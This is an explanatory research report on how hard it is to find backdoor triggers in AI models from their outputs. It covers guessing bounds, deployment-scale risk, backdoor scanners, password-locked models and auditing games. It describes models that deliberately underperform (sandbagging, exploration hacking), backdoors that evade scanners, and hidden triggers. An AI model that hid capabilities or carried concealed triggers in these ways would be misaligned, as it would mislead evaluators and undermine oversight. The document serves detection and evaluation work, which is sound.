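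Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose a trigger. On heads they use an obvious phrase, such as "open sesame", and on tails they use a random 128-bit string. The phrase has probability 1/2 and contributes half a bit of entropy. Each of the 2¹²⁸ strings has probability 2⁻¹²⁹, and together they contribute 129/2, or 64.5 bits. The total is 65 bits, the same as for a choice among about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ equally likely strings. But a tester who tries the obvious phrase first will find the trigger on the first query half the time.

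If that guess fails, the trigger is one of the random strings, and the tester has to search about 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A billion more guesses would leave the overall chance of success at 50%, to more than 25 decimal places. Continuing until the trigger is found would take about 2¹²⁶ guesses on average, or 8.5 × 10³⁷. Nearly all of that average comes from the half of cases in which the trigger is a random string and the tester would have given up.

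Entropy does put a floor under this average. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, considered a codebreaker who has to try the remaining keys one at a time. He proved that when the entropy H is at least 2 bits, the expected number of guesses in the best order is at least

2^H/4 + 1.

For the random PIN, this lower bound is 2,501 queries, about half the true average of 5,000.5. For the coin-toss trigger, it is about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, which is valid but lower than the true average by a factor of nearly 10¹⁹.

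Massey also showed that entropy gives no useful upper bound on the average number of guesses. His construction has one very likely value and a huge number of equally unlikely ones. For example, suppose the likely value is wrong about twice in a million cases, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over a billion other values. The entropy is then only about 0.0001 bits and the first guess is almost always right, but the expected number of guesses is about 1,000. Adding more unlikely values while reducing their total probability can keep the average there as the entropy shrinks towards zero.

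Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, proved a bound that follows uneven probabilities more closely. In its simplest form, for M possible values, the expected number of guesses is at least

(√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_M)² / (1 + ln M).

The square roots give more weight to the many unlikely candidates that dominate the average. For the coin-toss trigger, the bound is about 1.9 × 10³⁶, within a factor of 45 of the true average. For the random PIN, it is only 979, so Massey's bound is better there. Arikan's full version also applies when the guesser starts with a clue about the secret, such as the last digit of the PIN, and it bounds the averages of other powers of the number of guesses.

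Even the exact average is the wrong measure for someone who can make only a limited number of queries. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* argues this using the 32 million passwords that leaked from the gaming site RockYou in 2009. More than twenty of them looked like random 128-bit strings, and those alone push the average number of guesses above 2¹⁰⁶, although many of the other passwords were easy to guess. Bonneau also points out that Shannon's entropy measures a different game, in which the guesser may ask whether the secret belongs to any chosen group of candidates. A packed prompt allows a limited version of that game, with groups no larger than the prompt can hold.

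Bonneau prefers to measure either an attacker's chance of success within a fixed number of guesses or the number of guesses needed for a fixed chance of success. He applied these measures to almost 70 million Yahoo users' passwords. Against an attacker who tries a few guesses on each of many accounts, the passwords provided less than 10 bits of security, so they were no safer than a random choice from about 1,000 possibilities. Against an attacker with a stolen password file and the best possible dictionary, they provided about 20 bits, equivalent to a random choice from about a million.

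Those figures assume that the attacker knows exactly how popular each password is. Without that data, it is hard to put the guesses in the right order. Bonneau mentions two studies of the same MySpace passwords. The later one was about 100 times as efficient simply because it used a better word list. No comparable collection of triggers in AI models exists, so a tester has to build a list from ideas about who might have planted a trigger and why.

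Even a rough idea of what the trigger looks like can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. The nine-token Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B would be one of 10⁴⁵ candidates if its tokens were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. But a 10-million-token collection of Latin texts contains at most 10 million different nine-token phrases. If the trigger were among them and worked anywhere in a prompt, about 1,000 prompts of 10,000 tokens would be enough to find it. A tester would first need some reason to suspect Latin, and a careful attacker can defeat any search of this kind by choosing the trigger at random.

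### Test budgets and deployment volume

A model can pass a million random tests and still be unsafe. The probability that m random tests all miss a trigger of density ε is (1 − ε)^m. Setting this to 0.05 gives ε ≈ ln(20)/m, or about 3/m, so a million tests would miss a trigger with a density of 3 × 10⁻⁶ about one time in 20. If people then use the model a billion times a day, with inputs from the same distribution as the tests, that trigger fires about 3,000 times a day.

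| Tests without a failure | Density they leave open | Firings a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 |

To bring the last column down to one, the tester needs three billion clean tests, or three days' worth of use.

Real systems are already larger than this example. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, users send as many messages as a million-query test in about 35 seconds. Even if that test found no firings, the trigger could still fire up to 7,500 times a day. The same source puts weekly users at more than 700 million at the time. Use has probably grown since, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active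 users* (2026) suggests.

A risk of three in a million hardly changes a model's average loss, so Srivastava's measure of error stays small when tests and deployment match. The number of firings matters more when one firing could do serious harm. If deployment inputs differ from the tests, even the 3/m limit does not apply.

High volume does not expose every trigger. A random 128-bit string has a density of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ among all 128-bit strings. Even if people sent a billion random 128-bit strings a day, the trigger would practically never fire unless someone who knew it sent it. Large numbers of users matter most for triggers of intermediate density, such as about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, because a billion daily uses will probably hit triggers that a million tests would probably miss.

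Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployment can involve billions a day. They propose a way to forecast failures that a small test set never produces. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the bad behaviour, instead of recording whether the query led to a bad answer. A query that the model refuses 99 times in 100 may still have an elicitation probability of 1%.

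The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. It then fits a straight line to those scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extends the line to the rarer, more dangerous queries that a larger deployment should contain. For example, a test set of 1,000 queries can give an estimate for the worst query in 100,000.

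To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared these forecasts with the worst request in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of the experiments used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which strict black-box access does not provide.

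These results are encouraging for failures whose probability varies gradually across queries, because a small sample then contains mild versions of the worst cases. A password-like trigger has no mild versions, so any query that misses it has the same elicitation probability as on a clean model. If the whole sample misses the trigger, the ten highest scores, and the forecast based on them, would be the same for both models.

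## When do a model's answers make the search easier?

Identifying a random four-digit PIN can take up to 9,999 entries because each failure rules out only one number. Suppose a faulty keypad checks the digits from left to right and lights a lamp under the first wrong one. The tester enters 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on until the lamp moves off the first digit. This takes at most nine entries, because if nine digits are wrong, the tenth must be right. The tester then keeps that digit and repeats the process for the next one. Identifying all four takes at most 4 × 9 = 36 entries.

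A secret of k symbols, each with b possible values, takes at most k(b − 1) queries to find on the faulty keypad and at most bᵏ − 1 on the ordinary one. On the faulty keypad, a random 128-bit string would take at most 128 queries, and a trigger of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take at most about 300,000. At 1,000 queries a second, the search for the three-token trigger would take up to five minutes, compared with up to 31,700 years on the ordinary keypad.

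The search therefore takes exponentially many queries only when each miss reveals very little. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits of entropy. The first guess on an ordinary keypad removes only 0.0015 bits on average, because the tester was already almost certain that the door would stay shut. Learning whether the first digit is right would remove 0.47 bits on average.

### Features that can occur together

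Even with binary feedback, a miss can narrow the search if the query tests many candidates at once. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt has five particular features from a list of 1,000, such as containing code, mentioning a bank or including a date. The tester has the list but does not know which five matter, and there are about 8.25 trillion possible sets.

If all the features can occur together, a prompt with all 1,000 of them fires the trigger on the first query. To find the five responsible, the tester numbers the features and looks for the smallest m at which a prompt with only features 1 to m still fires the trigger. Feature m is the highest-numbered of the five. Binary search starts at m = 500 and halves the remaining range with each query, so it finds this feature in 10 queries, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The tester then keeps that feature in every prompt and searches the lower-numbered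 ones for the next.

Five searches take 50 queries, not counting the initial query that set off the trigger. In general, finding k features out of n takes about k·log₂(n) queries. This is close to the best possible, because 42 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) cases, which is fewer than the number of possible triggers. Every strategy therefore sometimes needs at least 43 queries.

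A failed query here rules out far more possibilities than a failed PIN entry. If the prompt with features 1 to 500 doesn't set off the trigger, the tester can rule out all 255 billion sets that lie entirely within those 500.

Adaptivity also greatly reduces the number of queries needed. If each of the five features appears independently in 1% of ordinary prompts, all five appear together in one prompt in 10 billion. A passive tester would need 10 billion prompts on average to see the trigger fire once, while an adaptive tester needs 51 to find it and identify its features. A trigger that rarely fires on ordinary prompts therefore isn't always hard to find.

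The PIN can also be described using 40 features, such as "the first digit is 4", where the lock opens when the right four are on. Each position holds only one digit, so every entry switches on exactly four features and tests one candidate PIN. The number of queries therefore again grows exponentially with the length of the PIN. If the tester could switch on all 40 features at once, the lock would open, and four binary searches would identify the PIN in at most 16 more queries.

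Triggers that require some features to be absent lie between these two cases. Suppose the trigger needs k features to be either present or absent in a particular combination. A prompt with every feature present will probably not activate it, and a prompt with random settings will activate it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 5, finding a prompt that works takes 32 tries on average, and binary search can then identify the features as before. For k = 40, it takes about a trillion tries, and if every feature matters, finding the trigger is equivalent to guessing a password.

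The shortcut also requires a list that includes all five of the trigger's features. If the tester leaves one out, the trigger will never fire during the search. The prompts must be able to hold hundreds of features without confusing the model.

### FAST and SLOW

Hwang and Seok (2026) prove in *What Response Marginals Miss* that the information in each answer, measured in bits, is not enough to tell how long a search must take. They study image classifiers with a backdoor that makes them give one target label to any image carrying the right trigger. The tester's task is "functional recovery", which means naming any trigger that works on at least a fixed share of images, whether or not it is the planted one. This is close to what "location" means in this report, except that the tester may name a trigger without having tried it.

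The tester knows the target label, the candidate triggers and how each possible model would answer each query. The only unknown is which of H possible models they are testing. Hwang and Seok ask how many queries the best adaptive strategy needs in the worst case, with no limit on computation between queries.

The construction uses two families of models, FAST and SLOW. In both, exactly one of H candidate triggers works on each model, and no two models share a working trigger. The families differ in which non-target labels their models return when a trigger fails. Under label feedback, the tester sees which label the model returned, while under binary feedback they learn only whether it was the target label.

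With H = 24, each family has 16 core models, numbered 0 to 15, and eight auxiliary models. Eight of the 24 candidate triggers work only on the auxiliary models, and these triggers are the most useful to query. They always fail on a core model, which returns label 1 or label 2.

In FAST, each of these failures reveals one binary digit of the core model's number. Model 11 is 1011 in binary, so four failed triggers are enough to identify it and the trigger that works. In SLOW, each failure mostly singles out one model. For example, one of the eight triggers returns label 1 on model 3 and label 2 on the other models from 0 to 7. Among models 8 to 15, it returns label 2 on model 11 and label 1 on the others.

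In both families, eight core models return label 1 and the other eight return label 2. Hwang and Seok match the families in this way for every query. If the hidden model is equally likely to be any of the H models, each label has the same probability in FAST as in SLOW, so a first query provides the same number of bits in both. Every trigger also has the same success rate on the corresponding models.

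FAST and SLOW differ from the second query onward. Suppose the hidden model is number 7. In FAST, the first answer leaves eight core models, the second leaves four, the third leaves two and the fourth leaves one. In SLOW, the first answer can also leave eight, models 1 to 8, but the second leaves models 2 to 7 and the third leaves 3 to 7. From then on, each query eliminates one model. The groupings in FAST cut across one another, while those in SLOW largely overlap, so later answers in SLOW give the tester little new information.

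For H of 12 or more, the optimal number of queries under label feedback is

FAST: log₂(2H/3)    SLOW: H/3 − 1.

FAST takes on the order of log H queries and SLOW takes on the order of H, where H is the number of possible models. With about 1.57 million possible models, FAST takes 20 queries and SLOW takes 524,287. The ratio between the two grows without limit as H increases, so no formula based only on success rates and label frequencies can predict the number of queries to within a constant factor.

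Under binary feedback, the tester can no longer tell label 1 from label 2, so each query only tests whether one particular trigger works. Both families then need H − 1 queries, just as a PIN lock with H possible codes does.

The gap remains even if the tester is allowed to fail sometimes. With H = 48 and a 50% chance of failure, FAST still needs at least four queries, SLOW at least seven and binary feedback 23. Hwang and Seok also construct a version in which each model has two working triggers and shares each with a neighbouring model, so the tester can succeed without identifying the model. At H = 48, the optimal number of queries is then 4 for FAST, 8 for SLOW and 23 for binary feedback.

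To show that real networks can behave this way, they trained 168 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The candidate triggers were black-and-white patterns of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom-right corner of the image. For each hidden model, they trained one FAST classifier and one SLOW classifier to return the prescribed labels.

| Possible models (H) | FAST, label feedback | SLOW, label feedback | Either family, binary feedback |
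|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

These numbers come from the theorem, which applies because the classifiers gave exactly the planned responses. Hwang and Seok tested every candidate trigger on every classifier, using one fixed photograph, and all 6,048 labels matched the planned ones. On 9,000 test images, each classifier had only one trigger that worked at least 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 94.5%, compared with 95.1% before the backdoors.

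The families are small and artificial. Even under binary feedback, a tester could try all 48 patterns in moments. The labels are informative only because Hwang and Seok trained the models to produce them, with about 16,000 examples for each pattern. A real attacker has no reason to make failed triggers reveal the right one, and a real tester would not have a table of every possible model's answers. The result shows that labels on misses can make the search far easier, but it does not show how often they do.

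Labels made little difference in a more ordinary test. Hwang and Seok ran one search method against backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, where a candidate trigger was any set of white pixels in an 8 × 8 square. With 32,768 queries, the search found a working trigger for a standard backdoor called BadNet in 87% of trials under binary feedback and 89% under label feedback. For GRASP, a backdoor designed to resist such searches, it succeeded in 8% and 7.5% of trials. It never succeeded against a third type, trained to ignore patterns with one trigger pixel missing. Hwang and Seok present these figures as descriptive only, because they had developed the search method on the same classifiers.

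The BadNet result still shows that a trained backdoor can be far from a point function. Testing one candidate took 96 queries, so the search tried at most 341 of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns. It would almost never have succeeded if only one pattern had worked and the others had given no clue. Either many patterns worked, or partly correct patterns changed the model's answer on some of the test images, and these binary results added up to a graded score that guided the search.

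### Trigger sets that earlier answers can't reveal

Srivastava's adaptive bound applies when no answer helps the tester choose a later query. He generates random trigger sets from a polynomial with m random coefficients, where m is the number of queries.

For three queries, the polynomial could be a + bx + cx², where x is the input and the result is the remainder after division by the prime 10,007. If inputs with remainders below 100 are triggers, the trigger density ε is about 1%. For any three different inputs and any three remainders, exactly one choice of a, b and c fits, much as exactly one curve of this form passes through three points. So a tester who knew the exact remainders for inputs 4820 and 4821 would still know nothing about the remainder for 4822. With m coefficients, the same holds for any m different inputs. This property is called m-wise independence.

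Earlier answers could help if the formula had only two coefficients, as in a + bx. If 4820 and 4821 both fired, their remainders would both be below 100. From 4821 to 4822, the remainder would change by the same amount as it did from 4820 to 4821, so 4822 would fire about half the time instead of 1% of the time.

The bound limits how accurately an adaptive tester can estimate deployment risk. As in the passive case, a fair coin toss decides whether the tester gets a safe model or an unsafe one, here with a random trigger set. By Yao's principle, every tester's worst-case error is at least the lowest average error achievable in this game.

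The strategy and the transcript so far determine the next query, and that query's number is independent of the numbers of all earlier queries. The query therefore hits the trigger with probability ε whatever the earlier answers were, so the chance of at least one hit in m queries is at most mε.

If none of them fires, the transcript is the same as the safe model's, so the tester has to report the same estimate, r, in both cases. Let L be the gap in average loss between trigger inputs and all others, as before. A random trigger set has an average density of ε in deployment too, so the two models' risks differ by εL on average. However the tester chooses r, its distances from the two risks add up to at least εL. The game produces a safe model half the time, and an unsafe model with no hits at least (1 − mε)/2 of the time. The average error is therefore at least

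(εL/2)(1 − mε),

provided the queried inputs make up a negligible share of deployment. Srivastava's theorem gives half this value, (εL/4)(1 − mε), because he counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks.

Finding the first trigger is hard if every input has only a small chance of being one. This condition is weaker than Srivastava's independence condition, under which even a hit gives the tester no information about where the other triggers are. Until a query fires, a non-random tester's queries form a fixed list, as they do at the keypad. If no input has more than an ε chance of being a trigger, m queries therefore find one with probability at most mε. This bound doesn't limit the search for the five-feature trigger, because the prompt with all 1,000 features is certain to fire.

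Srivastava describes his models as worst cases and does not claim that ordinary training produces them. He leaves open whether adaptive testers do better than passive ones on more specific classes of model. They clearly do on models with the five-feature trigger. A randomly scattered trigger set also has a drawback for anyone who wants to use it, because it can't be concentrated on the occasions when misbehaviour would matter most.

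### What output probabilities could add

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities could reveal a partly correct trigger when the text does not. Suppose a model produces a hidden output with probability 10⁻⁹ on ordinary prompts, and with probability 10⁻⁶ when the first of three trigger tokens is right. After guessing that token, a tester who reads only text would need about a million samples to see the output once, while one who can read the probabilities would notice the thousandfold increase after one query. If each further correct token had a similar effect, the second tester could find the three tokens one at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take about 300,000 queries instead of 10¹⁵.

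A model's output probabilities can guide the search only if the tester knows which output to watch and the hidden behaviour responds to part of the trigger. If the behaviour is a point function, meaning that only the exact trigger sets it off, the probabilities are no more useful than the text. Experiments are needed to find out whether near misses can set off trained behaviours.

A tester without access to probabilities can estimate them by sending the same prompt repeatedly. A few hundred samples are enough to distinguish an output with a 50% chance from one with a 60% chance, but rare outputs take far more.

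*GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes a search method, SODA, that used a model's full output scores to recover exact planted triggers. The model was built for the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, where the winning team had recovered almost none. SODA found the examples listed in the paper in under 1,000 iterations, but it started from the scores the model produces when given the trigger. A tester would need a triggered answer to get those scores, so the result doesn't help with the initial search. The paper also notes that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek offered token probabilities through their APIs at the time.

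### What published scanners assume they can see

Researchers describe many backdoor scanners as "black-box", but the scanners need different kinds of feedback. Hwang and Seok note that, among scanners for image classifiers, B3D needs class probabilities, while AEVA uses only the final label.

Scanners for language models vary just as much in what they need from the model. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) requires the probabilities of the next token at every step. *ICLScan* works through an ordinary black-box interface by placing examples in the prompt. The method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) needs only text.

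| Scanner | Feedback it needs | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | 20 clean prompts and a hidden output that stays the same across prompts |
| ICLScan | The model's replies | The tester knows what type of behaviour the backdoor produces |
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Text | The tester can recognise malicious output |

BAIT searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also teaches it to follow each word of that sentence with the next. If a tester supplies the first word, the model may continue the sentence without any trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary, in turn, to 20 harmless prompts. On a backdoored model, the first token of the hidden output leads to the same continuation almost every time, whereas a clean model's continuations vary with the prompt.

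One of the test models had a hidden sentence that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the correct next word, "have", had an average probability of only 0.17, compared with 0.26 for "are". When the choice is uncertain, BAIT looks one step further. After "We have", the word "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first step takes 640,000 queries, and promising candidates need more. By comparison, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible hidden outputs of seven tokens. The number of queries in the scan also doesn't depend on the trigger's length, so a random 128-bit trigger would offer no extra protection. The query bounds don't apply here because they assume that the model behaves like a clean one on every input outside the trigger set, and a model that completes its hidden sentence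 after the first word breaks that assumption.

Shen and colleagues measured how well BAIT's scores separated backdoored models from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BAIT averaged 0.98 on open models, while five methods that search for the trigger and the output together averaged 0.61. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT won both language-model rounds of the TrojAI programme. It also worked on three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored, although OpenAI's interface showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT recovered two of the hidden outputs exactly and five of the seven tokens in the third.

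An attacker who knows about BAIT can train the model to break up the hidden sentence when the trigger is absent. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering words from the sentence through harmless answers. The backdoor escaped detection once they altered 40% of the training examples. However, the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by about a third, and the hidden output appeared on 10% of prompts without the trigger.

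BAIT also depends on the hidden output being fixed. *Probe before You Talk* instead studies backdoors that make a model obey whatever harmful request comes with the trigger, so there is no single sentence to reconstruct. The paper assumes that the tester can interact with the model only through text.

According to Hasan and Hossain, ICLScan teaches the model a second trigger through a few examples in the prompt. Backdoored models learn the new trigger from a small minority of the examples, while clean models follow the majority. The scan takes 10 to 20 queries and, like BAIT, detects a backdoor without finding its original trigger.

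Hasan and Hossain search for triggers by giving a model an ordinary prompt, then repeatedly feeding each answer back as the next prompt. They expect the text to drift towards the data used to fine-tune the model. They tested six backdoored models with 20 starting prompts each and up to ten steps per prompt. The method found backdoors in five of the six models, although only 19% of runs succeeded. When they repeated the same prompt instead, one of 120 runs succeeded.

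Each of those five models' triggers could be found within 200 queries using only text. However, the triggers were specific words, and Hasan and Hossain had designed the backdoors to print explicit malicious strings, which are much easier to recognise than a subtly bad answer.

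## What do password-locked models show?

A password-locked model is a language model trained to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a model that sandbagged on them would look safer than it is.

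Guessing the exact password would have taken an impractical number of queries. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden capabilities without the password, often by training the model on a single correct answer.

### How the lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do the task well. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability. For example, a prompt for translating French words into English may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from a tester if such a prompt exists and the tester doesn't know it. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability because an untried prompt might still work.

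To build a lock, they collected answers from a strong model and a weak one. Each problem x appeared in the training data in two forms:

x → the weak model's answer

password + x + password → the strong model's answer

The locked model learned to imitate both strong and weak answers. For the coding task, it started as Deepseek-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model. The strong answers came from a copy of that model fine-tuned (trained further) on GPT-4's solutions. The weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, which Greenblatt and colleagues first trained on the strong model's answers so that it would at least attempt the problems.

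They used four main tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

For the multiple-choice questions, the correct answers replaced a strong model's answers. In every task, 40% of the problems were used to train the lock, 30% to try to recover the capability, 20% to measure the results, and 10% to train the weak model.

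The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. A model trained only on prompts with this sentence and prompts with nothing added might learn to unlock for any added sentence. To prevent this, Greenblatt and colleagues put a decoy in 80% of the prompts paired with weak answers. The roughly 40 decoys included chess moves, random identifiers and remarks about swordfish. One decoy, "Be careful when reading these questions", is similar in meaning to the password.

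### The cost of guessing the password

The password is an ordinary English sentence of 49 characters, or about ten tokens. A common estimate is that English text carries about one bit of information per character, which would make the password as hard to guess as a random 49-bit string. Trying all 5.6 × 10¹⁴ such strings at 1,000 queries a second would take about 18,000 years. If the password's tokens had instead been chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be about 10⁵⁰ candidates.

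The real search would be harder in one way. An unlocked model still gets some problems wrong, and a locked one gets some right, so the tester may need several problems to check each candidate password. The search could also be much easier. People often tell language models to read a question carefully, so a tester who tried common instructions might come close to the password early. The estimate also assumes that only the exact sentence works, which the training does not guarantee.

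Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to unlock their models through prompts alone, so their results do not show how many queries that would take. They say the models seem poorly suited to testing prompt-based methods such as jailbreaking, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist such methods.

### What fine-tuning recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to problems without the password, rather than searching for the password. For the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. When they used one demonstration, they trained the model on the same answer between 256 and 1,024 times, choosing the number of repetitions that gave the best test results.

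Restoring the locked performance on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that longer answers need fewer because they contain more information and are harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits, while a page of code shows the style and quality expected of the model over hundreds of tokens.

On three of the tasks, good demonstrations brought performance close to the level with the password. A large gap remained on the other, explaining errors in code. The strong model had learned that task partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and its answers had become better than the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own answers as the demonstrations instead, the gap nearly closed.

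Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. Training on answers from Llama-7B raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their level with the password, no matter how many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's test of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

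Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues divided the mathematics problems into algebra, geometry and number problems, and gave each group its own password. Training on 512 demonstrations from one group usually unlocked the other groups about as well as training on all of them together. The same happened with a model locked on both mathematics and code. However, the locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with. These models did better without the right password, and worse with it, than models with a single password.

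A lock added by fine-tuning might also be unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the task before the lock, but the number of demonstrations was still small.

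### Changing the lock instead of guessing the code

These results are consistent with the query bound, which applies to a tester who can only send inputs to a fixed model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it is a form of white-box access in Casper and colleagues' terms. It can unlock the hidden behavior for any input without revealing the password, so a longer password doesn't make the work take longer.

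Each training step makes the demonstrated answer more likely on a prompt without the password. The same weights process every prompt, so the change also affects the model's answers to other problems. Nobody has to search through possible passwords, so their number doesn't affect how much training is needed. Greenblatt and colleagues tried different passwords and found only very minor differences in how well the models performed after locking and after unlocking.

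Unlike someone guessing a PIN, the tester also knows what a good answer looks like. Training on one solved problem is unlikely to teach a model with Pythia-1B's coding ability to program as well as Deepseek, but it can make a model that already has that ability use it by default. A large improvement after very little training is therefore evidence of a hidden capability, which means fine-tuning can detect the lock without finding the trigger.

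### When nobody can write a good answer

If no good demonstrations exist but the tester can recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning is the obvious alternative. Greenblatt and colleagues used a version they call expert iteration. In each round, the locked model answered 640 problems, and they trained it on the 64 best answers. Over 50 rounds, they generated and graded 32,000 answers.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors. It did much worse on MATH problems when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at them that the locked model seldom produced a correct answer to reinforce. It also failed on models trained to output random tokens when the password was absent.

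The arithmetic is the same as for random tests, except that the tester is waiting for a rare answer instead of a rare input. If one answer in 1,000 is good, the first round of 640 answers has a 47% chance of including a good one. If one in a billion is good, the chance is only about three in 100,000 even across all 32,000 answers. Until a good answer appears, the training has nothing useful to reinforce.

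A model could exploit this by avoiding good answers during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models to follow specific strategies for underperforming, and these models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. This was partly because GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to the same problem and gets no signal about how to improve if they all earn the same reward. Training on ordinary worked examples still recovered the capabilities quickly.

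In a post about the 2024 paper *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, Roger and Greenblatt say the results support a hypothesis they call "no sandbagging on checkable tasks". They expect it to be roughly right in practice for many tasks but probably wrong in general. In the slides for the paper, the team calls the results moderate evidence against successful sandbagging where good demonstrations exist, and weaker evidence where testers can only judge the answers. The experiments give little reassurance where testers have no good demonstrations and can't judge the answers, as might happen in research beyond human ability.

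### Known capabilities and unknown behaviours

Fine-tuning also helps much less if the hidden behaviour is bad and the tester wants to remove it. Roger and Greenblatt call password-locked models "reverse backdoors", because the trigger switches on behaviour the tester wants to see.

| | Password-locked model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Weak answer | Good answer |
| Prompt with the trigger | Strong answer | Bad answer |
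| Tester's aim | The triggered behaviour on every prompt | The triggered behaviour on no prompt |
| Good demonstrations on ordinary prompts | Conflict with the model's answers | Mostly match the model's answers |

The last row matters because training mainly corrects errors. If the model gives the next token of a demonstration probability p, the standard training method raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.99 for a locked model that gives the right token a probability of 1%, but only 0.01 for a backdoored model that already gives it 99%. Most of the backdoored model's small change also affects behaviour that was never the problem.

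The bank in the earlier example could train its loan classifier on thousands of correctly decided applications and still leave the backdoor in place, because none of them would contain the trigger. To train against the backdoor, the bank would need an application that sets it off, so it would first have to find the trigger. Jang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning without the trigger largely failed to remove the backdoors in the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*.

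A tester who knew what the bad behaviour was could train the model to show it, but that would not prove that a trigger existed. The model might have learned the behaviour from the demonstrations. This matters less for capabilities, because a developer assessing danger may want to know which ones a little training can bring out, whether or not someone hid them.

### The UK auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find the locked models without being told which they were. The work came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and a blue team had to identify those two.

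One locked model, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The red team trained it to reproduce the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama unless a string of otherwise unused tokens came before the system prompt. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its "password" was the indentation of the list of available tools. The usual four spaces kept it locked, and two spaces unlocked it.

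In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly and was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. It had tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses. Cedar improved less with these prompts than two harmless models did.

Oak's trigger, two-space indentation, is simple enough to try in one query. But it improved Oak's score on the hacking exercises by only 13 percentage points, so a tester would have to run many exercises in each format to notice the difference. A trigger like this is hard to find mainly because the tester has to think of the right comparison and measure a modest effect, rather than because there are many possible passwords.

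In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Cedar improved greatly after fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, and the team identified it. They ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, far more than the password did, so the improvement would have overstated how much Oak was underperforming without the password.

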